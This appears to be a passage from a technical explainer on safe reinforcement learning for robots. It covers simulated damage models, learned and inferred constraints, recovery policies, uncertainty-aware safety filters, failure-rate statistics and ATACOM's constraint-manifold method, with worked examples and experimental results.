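If two situations look identical to the filter, it has to block the action in both or allow it in both, whatever the threshold. At the 2% setting, the planner reached 39% of the reachable goals with the ordinary world model's filter, 32% with the filter from the version trained on safety labels, and 72% with the separate encoder's filter, the same as with no filter. The 2% limit applies only to hazards as a whole. All three filters missed about 2% of all hazards, but the ordinary world model's filter missed 15.3% of those caused by the block, compared with 11.6% for the version trained on safety labels and 2.9% for the separate encoder.

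## How does a robot find out what counts as damage?

A safety critic learns to predict whatever someone has labelled a failure, and a budget limits whatever the cost function measures, so both need a definition of harm.

The simplest way to define damage for a robot is to set a limit on a sensor reading, such as a motor's temperature. But ordinary robots have no sensor for the stress inside a block of tofu or the growth of a crack in a gear, so researchers also use simulators, human labels, example images and demonstrations of safe behaviour.

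| Source | What people supply | Harm it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Sensor | A limit on the reading | Anything the sensor does not measure |
| Simulated damage | Fragility settings for each object | Damage that the formula leaves out |
| Human labels | A judgement on recorded outcomes | Failures that nobody recorded or can see |
| Example image | A picture of the outcome to avoid | Outcomes unlike those in the training images |
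| Safe demonstrations | Skilled behaviour and, usually, the reward behind it | Harm that the expert had no reason to risk |

### Simulated damage

In most robot simulators, a plate can fall onto a counter without breaking. *OOPSIEVERSE* (Balaji, Bahety and colleagues, 2026) adds damage to two existing simulators. It gives every tracked object, including the robot, a health value that starts at 100 and reaches 0 when the object is completely damaged. Each rigid part of an object has its own health value, and the object's health is the lowest of these.

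To calculate mechanical damage, the software splits each contact force on a part into a component along the part's acceleration and a component at right angles to it. Adding up the sizes of these components gives $F_\parallel$, which mostly reflects impacts, and $F_\perp$, which mostly reflects squeezing and steady pushing. The load on the part is

$$\varepsilon = \alpha F_\parallel + \beta F_\perp,$$

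where $\alpha$ and $\beta$ set how sensitive the part is to each. The damage at that time step is

$$d = \Lambda \max(\varepsilon - E,\ 0).$$

Loads below the threshold $E$ do no damage, and the scale $\Lambda$ sets how quickly health falls above it. For a wineglass, $\alpha$ is 1, $E$ is 15 and $\Lambda$ is 100. An impact with a force of 14 leaves the glass intact, but a force of 16 removes all 100 health points in one step. For the robot, $\beta$ is 1, $E$ is 70 and $\Lambda$ is 0.2. A steady squeeze with a force of 100 removes 6 health points per step and destroys the robot in 17 steps.

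The robot's $\alpha$ is only 0.01, so an impact needs a force of more than 7,000 to do any damage by itself. That may suit a household arm that mostly risks pressing too hard on a counter, but it would be a bad setting for a walking robot, whose knee gears can break from impacts.

Similar rules cover heat and liquids. An object loses health in proportion to how far its temperature is outside a permitted range, or to how many liquid particles above a tolerated number touch it. None of the rules can represent fatigue, because a million loads just below the threshold leave an object's health at 100, whereas Miner's rule would add up the damage from each load.

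People choose all these settings. A wine bottle starts to lose health at a load of 50 and a beer bottle at 15, although their other settings are the same. Balaji and colleagues provide values for the objects in their tasks and suggest that users start from a similar object and adjust its values by trial. They aim to approximate damage reasonably well, not to model every material exactly.

The software comes with 32 tasks, 17 in one simulator and 15 in the other, based on 21 designs. They include picking up an egg, pouring water near a laptop and adding wood to a burning fireplace. Most can be done either quickly, at the risk of damage, or more carefully, without that risk. GR00T, a general-purpose robot control model from Nvidia, opened a microwave door in 92% of trials but did so without damage in only 4%.

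Balaji and colleagues then used the damage in reinforcement learning by multiplying it by a fixed weight and subtracting the result from the task reward. They point out that the damage could also serve as the cost in a CMDP. They counted a run as safe if the robot completed the task and every object's health stayed above 95.

| Simulated task | Starting point | Safe completion without damage penalty | Safe completion with damage penalty |
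|---|---|---|---|
| Shelving a cereal box among fragile objects | Policy trained on demonstrations | 13% | 33% |
| Moving a cup of water | Policy trained on safe and unsafe demonstrations | 20% | 100% |
| Placing a plate on a counter | Training from scratch | Almost 0% | More than 80% |

Without the penalty, the robot learned to drop the plate, because falling quickly brought the plate closer to the target. The cereal-box policy improved least, possibly because training for that task adjusted only the random input from which the policy generates its movements.

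A real robot cannot read an object's health, so the team judged its hardware tests by visible outcomes, such as a toppled bottle or water on a laptop. The team trained two policies by imitation learning. The first learned from demonstrations that people had recorded without seeing the health values. The second learned from demonstrations recorded both with and without those values on display, excluding any in which an object's health fell below 95. In 20 real trials of each policy, across shelving and pouring, the first behaved unsafely in 75% and the second in 15%. The simulated damage therefore helped to prevent real accidents, but the team did not test whether a real wineglass breaks at the chosen threshold.

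### Labels and example images

If people label the failures, nobody has to write a formula for damage, but someone has to recognise each failure. That was easy in the Skittles experiment, where the spills were visible. However, with a yes-or-no label, spilling one Skittle counts the same as spilling most of the bag.

With *AnySafe*, the user instead shows the robot an image of the outcome to avoid. An encoder turns this image and the current camera view into latent states, and the system counts the current state as a failure if the two are similar enough. During training, the researchers used images from their recordings as possible constraints, so a single filter learned the unsafe sets for many images.

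Raw image features were a poor measure of similarity, so the researchers trained another network on labelled positions. They tested the result on a simulated car that had to avoid the position shown in an image. Starting from states where it could still avoid failure, the car stayed safe in 92.4% of runs, compared with 83.6% without that network and 90.8% with a filter trained for only one forbidden region.

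The similarity measure ignored the car's heading, because a car in the forbidden region has failed whichever way it faces. But the unsafe set depends on heading, since a car near the region may be driving towards or away from it. When the researchers gave the filter only the features used to measure similarity, the share of safe runs fell to 50.4%.

The user can also set the distance that counts as too close. The researchers labelled pairs of images as similar if the cars in them were within a chosen distance, then used conformal calibration to set the threshold. With distances of 0.3, 0.4 and 0.5 metres, the car's closest approach averaged 0.38, 0.48 and 0.57 metres respectively.

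*AnySafe* compared its filter with three ordinary filters, each trained for a different forbidden region, on a real arm that swept sweets across a table. When the image showed sweets between two of those regions, only *AnySafe*'s filter detected the danger.

However, a robot can't tell from an image alone what is wrong with it. A picture of sweets in a corner could mean that the sweets must stay out of the corner, or that the brush must. The researchers settled this in advance by labelling the positions of the sweets. They also tested only the kinds of images that the world model had seen in training, and left unfamiliar ones to future work.

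### Inferring a constraint from safe behaviour

Inverse constraint learning needs no examples of harm. Its evidence is the better-paying routes that an expert passes up.

Suppose a delivery earns 100 points minus one point per second. A robot can go through a corridor in 20 seconds, for 80 points, or across a yard in 35 seconds, for 65. The expert always crosses the yard. If the learner is given this reward formula, it can infer that something in the corridor is forbidden.

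But the expert may simply dislike the corridor, perhaps because its rough floor shakes the cargo. If the shaking subtracts 20 points, the corridor is worth only 60, and the expert would cross the yard even if nothing were prohibited.

A second task can help the learner tell dislike from prohibition. Suppose a locked gate lengthens the yard route to 60 seconds, so that it earns 40 points. An expert who dislikes the corridor by 20 points now uses it, while one who must never enter it still crosses the yard. But an expert who dislikes the corridor by more than 40 points crosses the yard in both tasks, so the learner still cannot tell whether the corridor is disliked or prohibited.

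A robot that wrongly treats a rough floor as forbidden wastes time avoiding it. If people work in a corridor and the robot learns only a 50-point penalty for entering it, the robot will drive through the corridor, even with people in it, whenever the detour would lose more than 50 points.

Chou, Berenson and Ozay (2018), in *Learning Constraints from Demonstrations*, avoid this ambiguity by assuming that the learner already knows the expert's cost function, such as path length. For each demonstration, their algorithm generates lower-cost paths that the robot could physically have followed. Every state in a demonstration must be safe, and every lower-cost path must contain at least one unsafe state. The algorithm then looks for a map of unsafe cells that satisfies all these conditions.

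They illustrated this on a grid of 25 cells, which allows about 33.6 million maps. Four demonstrations reduced the number to 256, and adding the more efficient paths reduced it to three. No further demonstration could distinguish between these three, because every more efficient path through one of the two uncertain cells also went through the other.

A learner can know that a path is unsafe without knowing which part of it is. To narrow it down, the algorithm can change one point in a demonstration and keep the rest. If the changed path scores better on the task objective, the new point must be unsafe. This works only near the edge of the unsafe region. A path that goes deeper also crosses the edge, so the learner cannot tell whether the inside is unsafe as well. Where the expert follows a straight line, a learner that assumes the expert takes the shortest path learns nothing about the areas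 on either side, because no shorter path exists.

People also rarely act perfectly, so for demonstrations from a driving simulator, Chou and colleagues treated an alternative path as certainly unsafe only if its cost was less than 90% of the human's. They gave alternatives between 90% and 100% a lower probability of being unsafe, but their map was less accurate than in the other experiments.

### Why the learned constraint may not transfer

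In the forest-driving example, the method recovered the unsafe set and not just the trees. Qadri and colleagues prove this by comparing the expert with a learner that has no constraint yet. A classifier learns to tell their states apart, and its best possible output is

$$\hat c(s) = \log \frac{\rho_{\text{learner}}(s)}{\rho_{\text{expert}}(s)},$$

where $\rho(s)$ measures how often each of them visits state $s$. The proof assumes that the learner's random exploration reaches every state, and that the expert visits every safe state. The expert never enters the unsafe set, so the denominator is zero, and the output infinite, exactly there. (Control engineers call this set the backward reachable tube of the failure set.)

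No real expert visits every safe state, and the formula gives an unvisited safe state the same infinite value as a dangerous one. Demonstrations of many tasks reduce this problem. Qadri and colleagues used about 200 tasks in which simulated cars drove around a circular obstacle. For both an agile and a less agile car, the learned constraint resembled the unsafe set calculated from the car's dynamics, with errors where the demonstrations were sparse.

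The agile car could turn away so quickly that its unsafe set was almost the same as the obstacle. Qadri and colleagues suggest that experiments with such agile systems led researchers to think these methods recover the failure set.

This matters when another robot uses the constraint. In the braking example, halving the braking power reduced the highest safe speed from 1.41 to 1 metre per second. A robot that uses a constraint learned on a robot with weaker brakes therefore drives more slowly than necessary. With a larger mismatch, the constraint might block the only route to the goal, so that no policy could reach the goal and satisfy the constraint.

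Transferring the stronger robot's rule to the weaker robot can be dangerous, depending on how the weaker robot uses it. At 1.2 metres per second, the weaker robot satisfies the rule but can no longer stop in time. A filter that checks only the current state would let it continue. Training a new policy under the rule works better, because the robot goes on to violate the rule during training and learns to slow down earlier.

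Qadri and colleagues also expect a new policy for a clumsy robot to be too cautious when it uses a constraint learned from a moderately agile one. But it should not be too cautious if the agile robot can do everything the clumsy one can, because the agile robot can then stay safe on any path where the clumsy one can, and the learned constraint does not forbid that path.

One proposal is to recover the failure set itself by learning a constraint from each of several robots and keeping only the states that all the constraints forbid. This would help most if the robots have different strengths, such as one that brakes well and another that turns well. If one robot can do everything the others can, the result is that robot's unsafe set.

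### Learning without unsafe data

Some inverse methods need recordings of robots that may have broken the constraint. Zhang, Chou and Chiu (2026), in *Learning Unknown Constraints without Unsafe Data via Optimality and Counterfactual Regularization*, use predictions instead. They train a model of the robot's dynamics on the expert's data, then use it to predict what would happen after slight changes to the expert's commands. If a changed sequence would earn more reward than the expert's own, including the estimated reward after the sequence ends, they treat it as forbidden.

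If the expert is perfect and the model is exact, such a sequence provably breaks the constraint at some step. Otherwise, it could have been part of a better safe solution, which the expert would have chosen. The proof does not identify the step, so the algorithm raises the average predicted constraint value over the whole sequence. This can mark harmless states as unsafe, although the team found that a large share of the states in the selected sequences did violate the constraint.

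In four simulated mazes, the team measured the overlap between the learned forbidden area and the true one, with 1 as a perfect match. The new method averaged 0.707, and the main competing method, which also used recordings that might contain violations, averaged 0.425. On five simulated robots, the new method's policies had 34.6% to 96.8% fewer violations. A four-legged robot called Ant broke its constraint in about 3 of every 1,000 steps instead of 88, and earned about 10% less reward.

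These results depend on a known reward and a nearly optimal expert. In a simpler test, the team knew the form of the constraint and had to find only one number, the position of a boundary. They recovered −2.98 for a simulated running robot, where the true value was −3. They recovered −2.05 for another robot, whose demonstrations fitted the conditions for an optimal solution less well.

### Asking for useful demonstrations

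A demonstration reveals little about obstacles far from the expert's path. Qiu, Chiu and Chou (2025), in *Active Constraint Learning in High Dimensions from Demonstrations*, therefore have the learner choose where each new demonstration starts and ends. Their algorithm represents the constraint with a Gaussian process, a statistical model that also estimates the uncertainty of its predictions. The algorithm finds a part of the constraint's boundary where the uncertainty is high, then picks a start and a goal so that a short path between them is likely to touch that part.

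With demonstrations from a simulated quadcopter, the algorithm correctly classified 99.2% of test points as safe or unsafe, compared with 94.2% when it chose the demonstrations' starts and goals at random. On three tasks with a simulated wheeled robot, it scored at least 99.5%, compared with 94.9% to 99.1% for random choice. It also made fewer errors than random choice on a real seven-joint arm. The method needs no violations, but it needs an expert who can provide the demonstrations it requests.

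Demonstrations can also come from ordinary human movement. In *Learning Keypoint Constraints from Visual Demonstrations for Safe Motion Planning*, Qiu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) track a few points on each object in videos with depth measurements. Their algorithm infers limits on the distances between objects and on how far an object may tilt. It assumes that the demonstrator prefers short movements, so a detour suggests a minimum clearance, which the algorithm takes to be the closest distance reached during the detour.

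In one task, a simulated arm had to carry a cup past an obstacle without tilting it more than 30 degrees. The arm met the learned constraints in all 1,000 trials. A competing method that used a vision-language model to propose constraints met them in 64.9% of trials, although it avoided the obstacle in 97.7%. Real robots also met the learned constraints in every trial of five tasks, with five or six trials per task. The learned clearances in these five tasks were wrong by 0.4 to 4.5 centimetres.

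The algorithm can also learn when a limit applies. In a pouring task, the cup had to stay upright on the way to the container and after pouring, but not during it. The algorithm identified both where each stage began and ended and which limits applied in it.

In a test with simulated tracking noise, an error of 1 centimetre in each coordinate changed the learned clearance by about 1.5 centimetres, and an error of 10 centimetres changed it by about 12.

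People still choose which kinds of constraint the algorithm considers, in this case distances and angles. These don't include contact force, which a camera doesn't measure. A video of someone lifting an egg shows where the fingers are but not how hard they press.

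## How much harm is done while a constraint is being learned, and does it hold afterwards?

A robot with a correct definition of harm still has to learn which actions cause harm, and it can do damage while learning.

Suppose a wheeled robot has only driven on bare concrete and now faces a painted patch with a wall behind it. The paint may grip as well as the concrete, or it may be so slippery that the robot cannot stop in time. The robot's past data are the same in both cases, so a learning algorithm will behave the same way. If the robot drives onto the patch at full speed, it hits the wall in the slippery case, and if it stays off, it never learns whether the patch was safe. No algorithm can explore the patch and guarantee that the robot won't crash unless someone supplies information that is not in the data.

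The robot could sensibly start by crossing slowly to measure the grip. This assumes that a slow crossing is harmless, which would be false if the paint covered a weak panel over a pit.

Vignola, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning*, call safe exploration without prior knowledge "ill-posed". Every guarantee of safety during learning therefore rests on an assumption. The assumption may be that a recovery controller can rescue the robot, that a model of the robot reliably estimates its own uncertainty, or that the starting policy is safe. Training in simulation avoids physical damage, but it relies on the simulator being close enough to the real robot for the constraint to hold there too.

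### Relying on a recovery controller

*Learning Locomotion Skills Safely in the Real World* (Yang, 2022) describes an early test on a real four-legged robot at Google. A learner policy practises the task until the robot enters a "safety trigger set", for example because its body is too low or tilted too far. A recovery policy then takes over. An approximate model predicts where the robot is heading, and the learner gets control back only if all the predicted states are safe. Recovery RL switches between policies in a similar way, but uses a learned safety critic to decide when.

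This approach assumes that the recovery policy can save the robot from any state in the trigger set. The team first calculated the set from the foot positions that still allow a recovery, then adjusted it on the real robot while a random policy was running. The learning and recovery policies both choose foot placements and settings such as the stepping frequency. A conventional controller calculates the motor torques, so the learner never sends random commands straight to the motors.

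The robot learned both an energy-saving walk and a "catwalk" without falling. In the catwalk, its left and right feet were only 9 centimetres apart, about 41% closer than normal. The physical robot fell four times while learning to balance on two diagonally opposite legs, although that policy had already trained in simulation. The team's theoretical analysis does not account for model uncertainty or nonlinear dynamics, so it does not guarantee the absence of falls seen in the two walking experiments.

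A recovery policy also complicates learning. PPO, a widely used learning algorithm, improves a policy using runs that the policy itself produced. If another controller chose some of the actions, PPO gives the policy credit or blame for them. Daneshmand, Khadiv and colleagues (2026), in *SafeExplorer*, correct this by leaving the recovery steps out of the policy update:

$$\nabla J = \mathbb{E}\left[\left(\sum_{t:\,s_t \in R} \nabla \log \pi(a_t \mid s_t)\right) r(\tau)\right].$$

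Here $J$ is the expected total reward when the learner and the recovery policy share control, and $R$ is the region where the learner has control. Each $\nabla \log \pi$ is the change in the policy's weights that would make the chosen action more likely. The sum includes only the learner's own actions, but the run's total reward $r(\tau)$ also includes rewards from everything that happened afterwards, even during a recovery. The learner can therefore learn from a fall that happens several steps after the action that led to it.

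The learner also imitates the recovery policy's actions, but only from recoveries that succeeded. The region $R$ starts small and grows during training.

Daneshmand and colleagues tested the method on three simulated robots, with ten training runs each. Separate simulated training had already produced the recovery policies.

| Simulated robot | Falls with ordinary PPO | Falls with SafeExplorer | Reduction | Reduction including falls while training the recovery policy |
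|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah, a two-legged runner | 3,899 | 15 | 255-fold | 21-fold |
| Ant, a four-legged robot | 37,600 | 866 | 43-fold | 2.0-fold |
| Unitree Go1, a quadruped | 17,458 | 830 | 21-fold | 2.8-fold |

The last column implies that the Ant fell roughly 18,000 times while its recovery policy was training, about twenty times as often as in the task itself. An engineer can reasonably leave those falls out of the count if they already have a recovery controller or can use one for many tasks, but not if they have to train one on the real robot.

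An imperfect recovery policy can be enough. The simulated Ant's policy completed only 70 to 91% of its recoveries in a separate test, yet all ten training runs reached the target reward. Without the rule about imitating only successful recoveries, at most two in ten runs did. But a poor recovery policy can be worse than none. On another simulated robot, weak recovery controllers led to about three times as many falls as ordinary PPO, and the robot failed to learn its task. Daneshmand and colleagues therefore recommend measuring how often a controller succeeds before relying on it in training.

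They also tried two methods that limit average falls to 0.05 per episode. Both met the limit on the HalfCheetah but not on the other two robots. On the Go1, Constrained Policy Optimization ended training at 0.96 falls per episode and caused 37,364 falls in total, more than twice as many as unconstrained PPO. These methods change the policy only after the robot has fallen, whereas a recovery policy can intervene before the fall.

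### Relying on a model's uncertainty

A robot can also test actions in a learned model before carrying them out. The model may be wrong about situations missing from its data, so the robot needs an estimate of where the model is reliable. A common solution is to train an ensemble, several neural networks that learn the same predictions from different starting weights. Their predictions usually differ more where they have less data, so the disagreement can be used to estimate where the model is unreliable.

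*Dyna-Style Safety Augmented Reinforcement Learning* describes Dyna-SAuR, a method that models the environment with an ensemble of seven networks and forbids both failures and states where the predictions are too uncertain. Each round first trains the networks on all the data collected so far, then trains a safety filter entirely inside the learned model. Finally, it trains a task policy that acts in the environment under the filter's control. The new data make the model more certain, so the next filter can be less restrictive.

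The experiments used a simulated cart that balances a pole and a simulated two-legged walker. Dyna-SAuR had at least 100 times fewer failures than the other methods, and at most one in the cart task. It earned at least as much reward as the other safe methods, but less than a similar method that ignored safety.

Failures are counted only after the initial data has been collected. A stabilizing controller supplied 30,000 steps of this data for the cart, and a partly trained policy supplied 4 million for the walker, in both cases with random actions mixed in. The researchers gave the competing methods the same amount of uncounted experience. At 50 commands a second, 4 million steps would take a real robot about 22 hours. Even with that much data, the region that the walker's filter classified as safe grew only modestly, and its performance stopped improving. The paper lists exploration in systems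 with many state variables as a limitation.

Vignola and colleagues do not mark uncertain states as forbidden. They require a policy to stay within its cost budget under every one of $M$ plausible models of the robot:

$$J_C(\pi, f^m) \le d - \Delta \quad \text{for } m = 1, \ldots, M.$$

Here $J_C(\pi, f^m)$ is the expected cost of policy $\pi$ if model $f^m$ is correct, $d$ is the budget, and $\Delta$ is a safety margin. Suppose the budget is 15, the margin is zero, and five models predict costs of 4, 6, 9, 12 and 19. Vignola and colleagues' method rejects the policy because the robot might behave as the last model predicts. A check on the average cost, which is 10, would accept it.

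With high probability, every policy the robot tries provably stays within the budget on average. The proof assumes that the real robot differs from an initial model by no more than a known amount, and that at least one policy is safe for every robot within that range. If enough models are drawn at random, at least one is likely to be close to the real robot, and the margin covers the remaining difference.

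The starting knowledge also limits what the robot can learn. The proof covers only policies the robot can reach from a safe starting policy through a continuous series of safe ones. If unsafe policies separate the best policy from the starting one, the robot may never find it.

This team also tested its method on a remote-controlled racing car that had to drive around tyres to reach a target. The constraint limited the kinetic energy lost in collisions with the tyres but allowed light contact. The team first recorded 25,000 steps, or about seven minutes at 60 commands a second, with a safe but mediocre policy. The car then learned for 75 episodes, and the team repeated the experiment three times.

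The car earned more reward than with the initial policy, and its collision cost stayed within the budget. When the team enforced the budget only on the average prediction, the car had higher costs during learning. The car did hit tyres, and "safe" here means that it lost little energy in those collisions. The mathematical guarantee does not cover this experiment, because it requires a Gaussian process model and the car used an ensemble of five neural networks.

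### Relying on a safe starting policy

If the starting policy is safe, an algorithm can try to keep it safe by limiting each update. *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* does this with a method called robust safe gradient flow. Let $V_1$ be the amount by which the policy's expected cost exceeds its limit, so that $V_1$ is negative for a safe policy. The algorithm calculates the update that would improve the reward, then finds the closest change $\xi$ in the policy's weights that satisfies

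$$\alpha V_1 + \nabla V_1^{\top} \xi + \frac{\beta}{2}\lVert \xi \rVert^2 \le 0.$$

The middle term predicts how the change will affect the cost. The last term allows for errors in this prediction, which grow with the size of the change. The constants $\alpha$ and $\beta$ set how cautious the updates are. The cost may rise if the policy is well within its limit, but the permitted rise shrinks as the policy approaches the limit. A control barrier function restricts a robot's movement in the same way, but here the restriction applies to the policy's weights.

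If the first policy is safe, then with high probability every later policy exceeds the limit by at most a small margin, which depends on how accurately the algorithm estimates the cost and its gradient. If it is unsafe, the violation shrinks towards that margin. The guarantee weakens with every update because each one could involve a bad estimate. To be 99% sure about 1,000 updates, the chance of a bad estimate has to be no more than 1 in 100,000 per update.

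The researchers trained policies for a Unitree G1 humanoid and a small Crazyflie drone in simulation, and measured the share of simulated episodes with at least one violation. For walking, violations included letting the body drop below 0.67 metres or tilt too far. With their method, the humanoid had far fewer violations than with ordinary PPO and eventually earned about as much reward. In a squatting task, the method was also safer than Constrained Policy Optimization and a Lagrangian method. A fixed penalty worked about as well, but only with the right weight, which varied a lot between tasks.

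The walking policy needed about 520 million simulated steps, or 120 days of continuous walking at 50 commands a second. The experiments did not meet some of the proof's conditions, including those on the number of runs per update and the size of the updates, so the proof does not explain the low violation rates. The rates are still evidence that the method works in practice.

The policies then ran on the real robots without further training. The humanoid walked, squatted and crawled, and the drone avoided obstacles moving towards it while staying inside its arena. These tests show that the policies can work on hardware, but the violation rates come from simulation.

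### After training

A policy that learned with a recovery policy may still need it. In Yang's efficient-gait task, use of the recovery policy fell from 20% to almost zero. In the two-leg balance task, it fell only from 82.5% to 67.5%, so the robot still relied on the recovery policy for most of its safety.

Daneshmand and colleagues tested whether the safe behaviour lasts by switching the recovery policy off after training. The Ant then fell 90 times on average during the evaluation, compared with 939 times for a policy trained with ordinary PPO, so it had learned much of the safe behaviour itself. The Go1 earned less reward without its recovery policy, which was still in control about 5% of the time at the end of training. The researchers recommend leaving the recovery policy on permanently.

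They also derived a limit on how much the total reward can change when the recovery policy is removed:

$$|J_{\text{alone}} - J_{\text{shared}}| \le \frac{2 r_{\max}}{(1-\gamma)^2}\,\beta.$$

Here $r_{\max}$ is the largest possible reward per step, and $\beta$ is now the discounted share of time that the learner would spend outside the region $R$ without the recovery policy. With $\gamma = 0.99$, the limit is informative only if $\beta$ is below 1%. Nobody can observe $\beta$ while the recovery policy is on. The formula also limits only the change in reward, not the number of falls.

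### When a world model wrongly predicts safety

A safety filter can stay on after training, but it may fail in situations its training data did not cover. Latent filters are especially prone to this because they rely on a world model's predictions.

Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025), in *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures*, describe a simulated car that has to avoid two regions. The world model's training data never showed the car entering one of them. When the researchers had the model predict what would happen if the car drove into that region, it predicted that the car would suddenly jump to a safe place elsewhere. The model had learned to produce images like those in its training data.

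Such errors can also affect how the filter rates familiar dangers. Its value function rates each state as if the robot will take the best available action, so one action wrongly predicted to be safe is enough to make a dangerous state look safe. The safety policy may then choose that action. Missing data make the filter too permissive here, which is more dangerous than the excessive caution it showed in the earlier test, where the training data contained no right turns.

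Checking whether the predicted image looks unfamiliar does not solve the problem, because the false prediction looks perfectly normal. Seo and colleagues instead check whether the step that led to it is unfamiliar. They train an ensemble to predict the next latent state and calculate

$$u = H(\text{combined prediction}) - \text{average of } H(\text{each prediction}),$$

where $H$ is an entropy, a measure of how spread out a prediction is. If all the networks predict the same wide range of outcomes, the two terms are equal and $u$ is zero. The outcome is random, but the networks have learned how random it is. If each network confidently predicts something different, the combined prediction is much more spread out than any single one, and $u$ is large.

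The filter then treats high uncertainty as a failure by replacing the usual margin $\ell(z)$ with

$$\tilde\ell = \min\{\ell(z),\ \kappa(\epsilon - u)\},$$

where $\epsilon$ is the highest uncertainty allowed and $\kappa$ is a positive scale. Suppose a predicted state looks safe, with $\ell(z) = 0.9$, but $u$ is 0.8, $\epsilon$ is 0.5 and $\kappa$ is 1. The new margin is −0.3, so the state counts as a failure. The rest of the reachability calculation stays the same, and the filter also learns to avoid states from which the robot can no longer get back to familiar ones.

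Seo and colleagues set $\epsilon$ by conformal calibration on recordings kept out of training. This limits how often the filter flags familiar steps as unfamiliar. It does not guarantee that the filter will catch a given share of unfamiliar steps, since the recordings contain none. The filter also treats unfamiliar actions as dangerous, so it will block some that are harmless.

The researchers tested the filter on three camera-based tasks, in simulation and on a real Franka arm. In one, a person steered the arm by remote control in a game of Jenga, where players pull blocks out of a tower. A Jenga tower can fall in far more ways than any training set can include. They report that the filter prevented failures despite the limited coverage of its training data, and that it intervened early with safe, familiar actions.

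### What trials without a failure prove

Engineers usually test a finished policy by running it many times and counting failures. If the true chance of failure is $p$ per trial, the chance of seeing no failures in $n$ independent trials is $(1-p)^n$. For $p = 0.01$ and $n = 300$, this is

$$0.99^{300} \approx 0.049.$$

A robot that fails in 1% of trials has about a 5% chance of completing 300 trials without a failure. If a robot does complete 300 trials without a failure, we can say with 95% confidence that its failure rate is below about 1%. For other numbers of trials without a failure, the limit is roughly 3 divided by the number of trials.

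| Trials without a failure | Highest failure rate still plausible (95% confidence) | Testing time at 10 seconds per trial |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 14% | 3 minutes |
| 300 | 1% | 50 minutes |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 2.8 hours |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 83 hours |

The filter that lifted a pan of wax off a hotplate in all 20 trials could still have a failure rate of up to 14%. Even a rate of 1% may be too high, because a robot that does a task 100 times a day would then have a 63% chance of failing at least once each day. One failure in 300 trials raises the upper limit on the failure rate from 1% to about 1.6%, and bringing it back to 1% takes about 470 trials in total, with no further failures.

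The calculation requires independent trials under the conditions in which the robot will work. Running a simulator 300 times from the same starting state, without randomness, counts as only one trial. Suppose a robot never fails on dry floors but falls in half of its trials on wet ones, and 5% of the floors it meets at work are wet. It would pass every test on a dry floor and then fail in 2.5% of trials at work. Similarly, tests with new gears do not show how the robot will behave when the gears are worn.

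The policy also has to stay the same throughout the test. Yang's robot learned two gaits without falling, but its policy kept changing, so those runs do not put an upper bound on the final policy's failure rate. For the same reason, a robot that keeps learning while in use needs new tests after each update, or some other protection that does not depend on the policy.

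## When is a hand-written limit the better choice?

A hand-written limit can protect a robot from its own policy because it stays the same whatever the robot learns. Suppose a joint hits a mechanical stop at 90 degrees. The manufacturer knows this number, so the robot doesn't have to hit the stop to discover it. A limit at 85 degrees works from the first random command of training. An engineer can read the rule, test it at its boundary and change it quickly, whereas changing what a safety critic predicts takes new data, training and tests.

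Robohub's *Robot reinforcement learning* (2021), written by the developers of a method called ATACOM, makes a similar argument about robots in general. Engineers often know a robot's kinematics (how its joint angles determine where its limbs are) and its dynamics (how forces move it). They can also write many constraints as formulas, including joint limits and the distance to a fixed obstacle. Without this knowledge, a robot may have to collide with things to learn constraints that an engineer could have written down.

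### Directions that respect the constraints

Many safety filters correct a policy's unsafe commands after it issues them. ATACOM (Acting on the Tangent Space of the Constraint Manifold) instead redefines the policy's action space so that even a random output produces a permitted movement.

The engineer writes the constraint as $k(s) \le 0$ and adds a slack variable $\mu \ge 0$, which measures how much room is left:

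$$k(s) + \mu = 0.$$

The combinations of state and slack that satisfy this equation form a surface called the constraint manifold. A point on a sphere stays on the sphere as long as its velocity is tangent to the surface. In the same way, ATACOM allows only movements tangent to the manifold, so the equation remains true. Because the slack cannot become negative, the robot stays within its limit.

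As an invented example, suppose a robot moves along a line towards a wall at $x = 1$ metre, and its command $u_x$ sets its velocity. The constraint is $x - 1 \le 0$, so the slack is the distance to the wall. The engineer chooses a function $\alpha(\mu)$ that is zero when the slack is zero, and lets the slack change at the rate $\alpha(\mu)\,u_\mu$. A tangent movement must satisfy

$$u_x + \alpha(\mu)\,u_\mu = 0.$$

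If the policy's output $u$ sets the speed along this tangent direction, the robot's velocity is

$$u_x = \frac{\alpha(\mu)}{\sqrt{1+\alpha(\mu)^2}}\;u.$$

With $\alpha(\mu) = 4\mu$, the robot moves at 97% of the requested speed a metre from the wall, 71% at 25 centimetres and 20% at 5 centimetres, and it stops at the wall.

The full formula has two more terms. One compensates for changes that the robot did not cause, such as an approaching obstacle. The other pulls the robot back to the manifold after small errors, which arise because the computer updates commands only at intervals. If the commands set acceleration, the constraint must also include speed, because a moving robot needs distance to stop.

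Liu, Bou-Ammar and colleagues (2024), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning on the Constraint Manifold*, tested how much their method depends on accurate information. A simulated robot had to reach a target among ten moving obstacles, whose top speed was 1.5 times its own. When the robot knew the obstacles' exact velocities, it reached the target without a collision in 87% of episodes. This fell to 58% when the robot estimated the velocities from noisy positions, and to 24% when it treated the obstacles as stationary. All three versions used the same distance constraint.

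Even perfect information did not prevent every collision, because the robot could not always outrun the obstacles. Robohub's article gives the example of predators that cooperate to trap their prey. The prey can avoid every predator at each step and still end up surrounded. ATACOM enforces limits step by step and does not guarantee safety over a longer period.

In a simulated air hockey task, Liu and colleagues used 21 constraints to keep a seven-joint arm within its joint ranges and away from the table. With an accurate model of the arm's top speed, 0.1% of training episodes had a violation, mostly because of the low control frequency and small tracking errors. Overestimating the top speed led to more violations, because the arm could not carry out the commands that would have kept it safe. Underestimating it generally led to fewer, although the arm hit the puck more slowly. An engineer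 who is unsure of the top speed can therefore use a low estimate to be safer.

The policy scored in 87% of attempts in simulation but only 12% when first run on a real arm. Small errors in the simulated arm and puck sent the real puck in the wrong direction. Liu and colleagues then continued training on the real arm, with ATACOM restricting its commands. The constraints described only the arm and the table, so the robot could learn how the puck moves by trial and error without unnecessary risk to the arm or table.

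In the wall example, ATACOM's original formula reduces the robot's speed to 20% of the requested value at 5 centimetres from the wall, even when the robot is trying to back away. In *Directional Constraints for Efficient Exploration in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Magliano, Liu and colleagues (2026) therefore calculate which limits a command would bring the robot closer to and apply the restriction only for those limits, so the robot can retreat at full speed.

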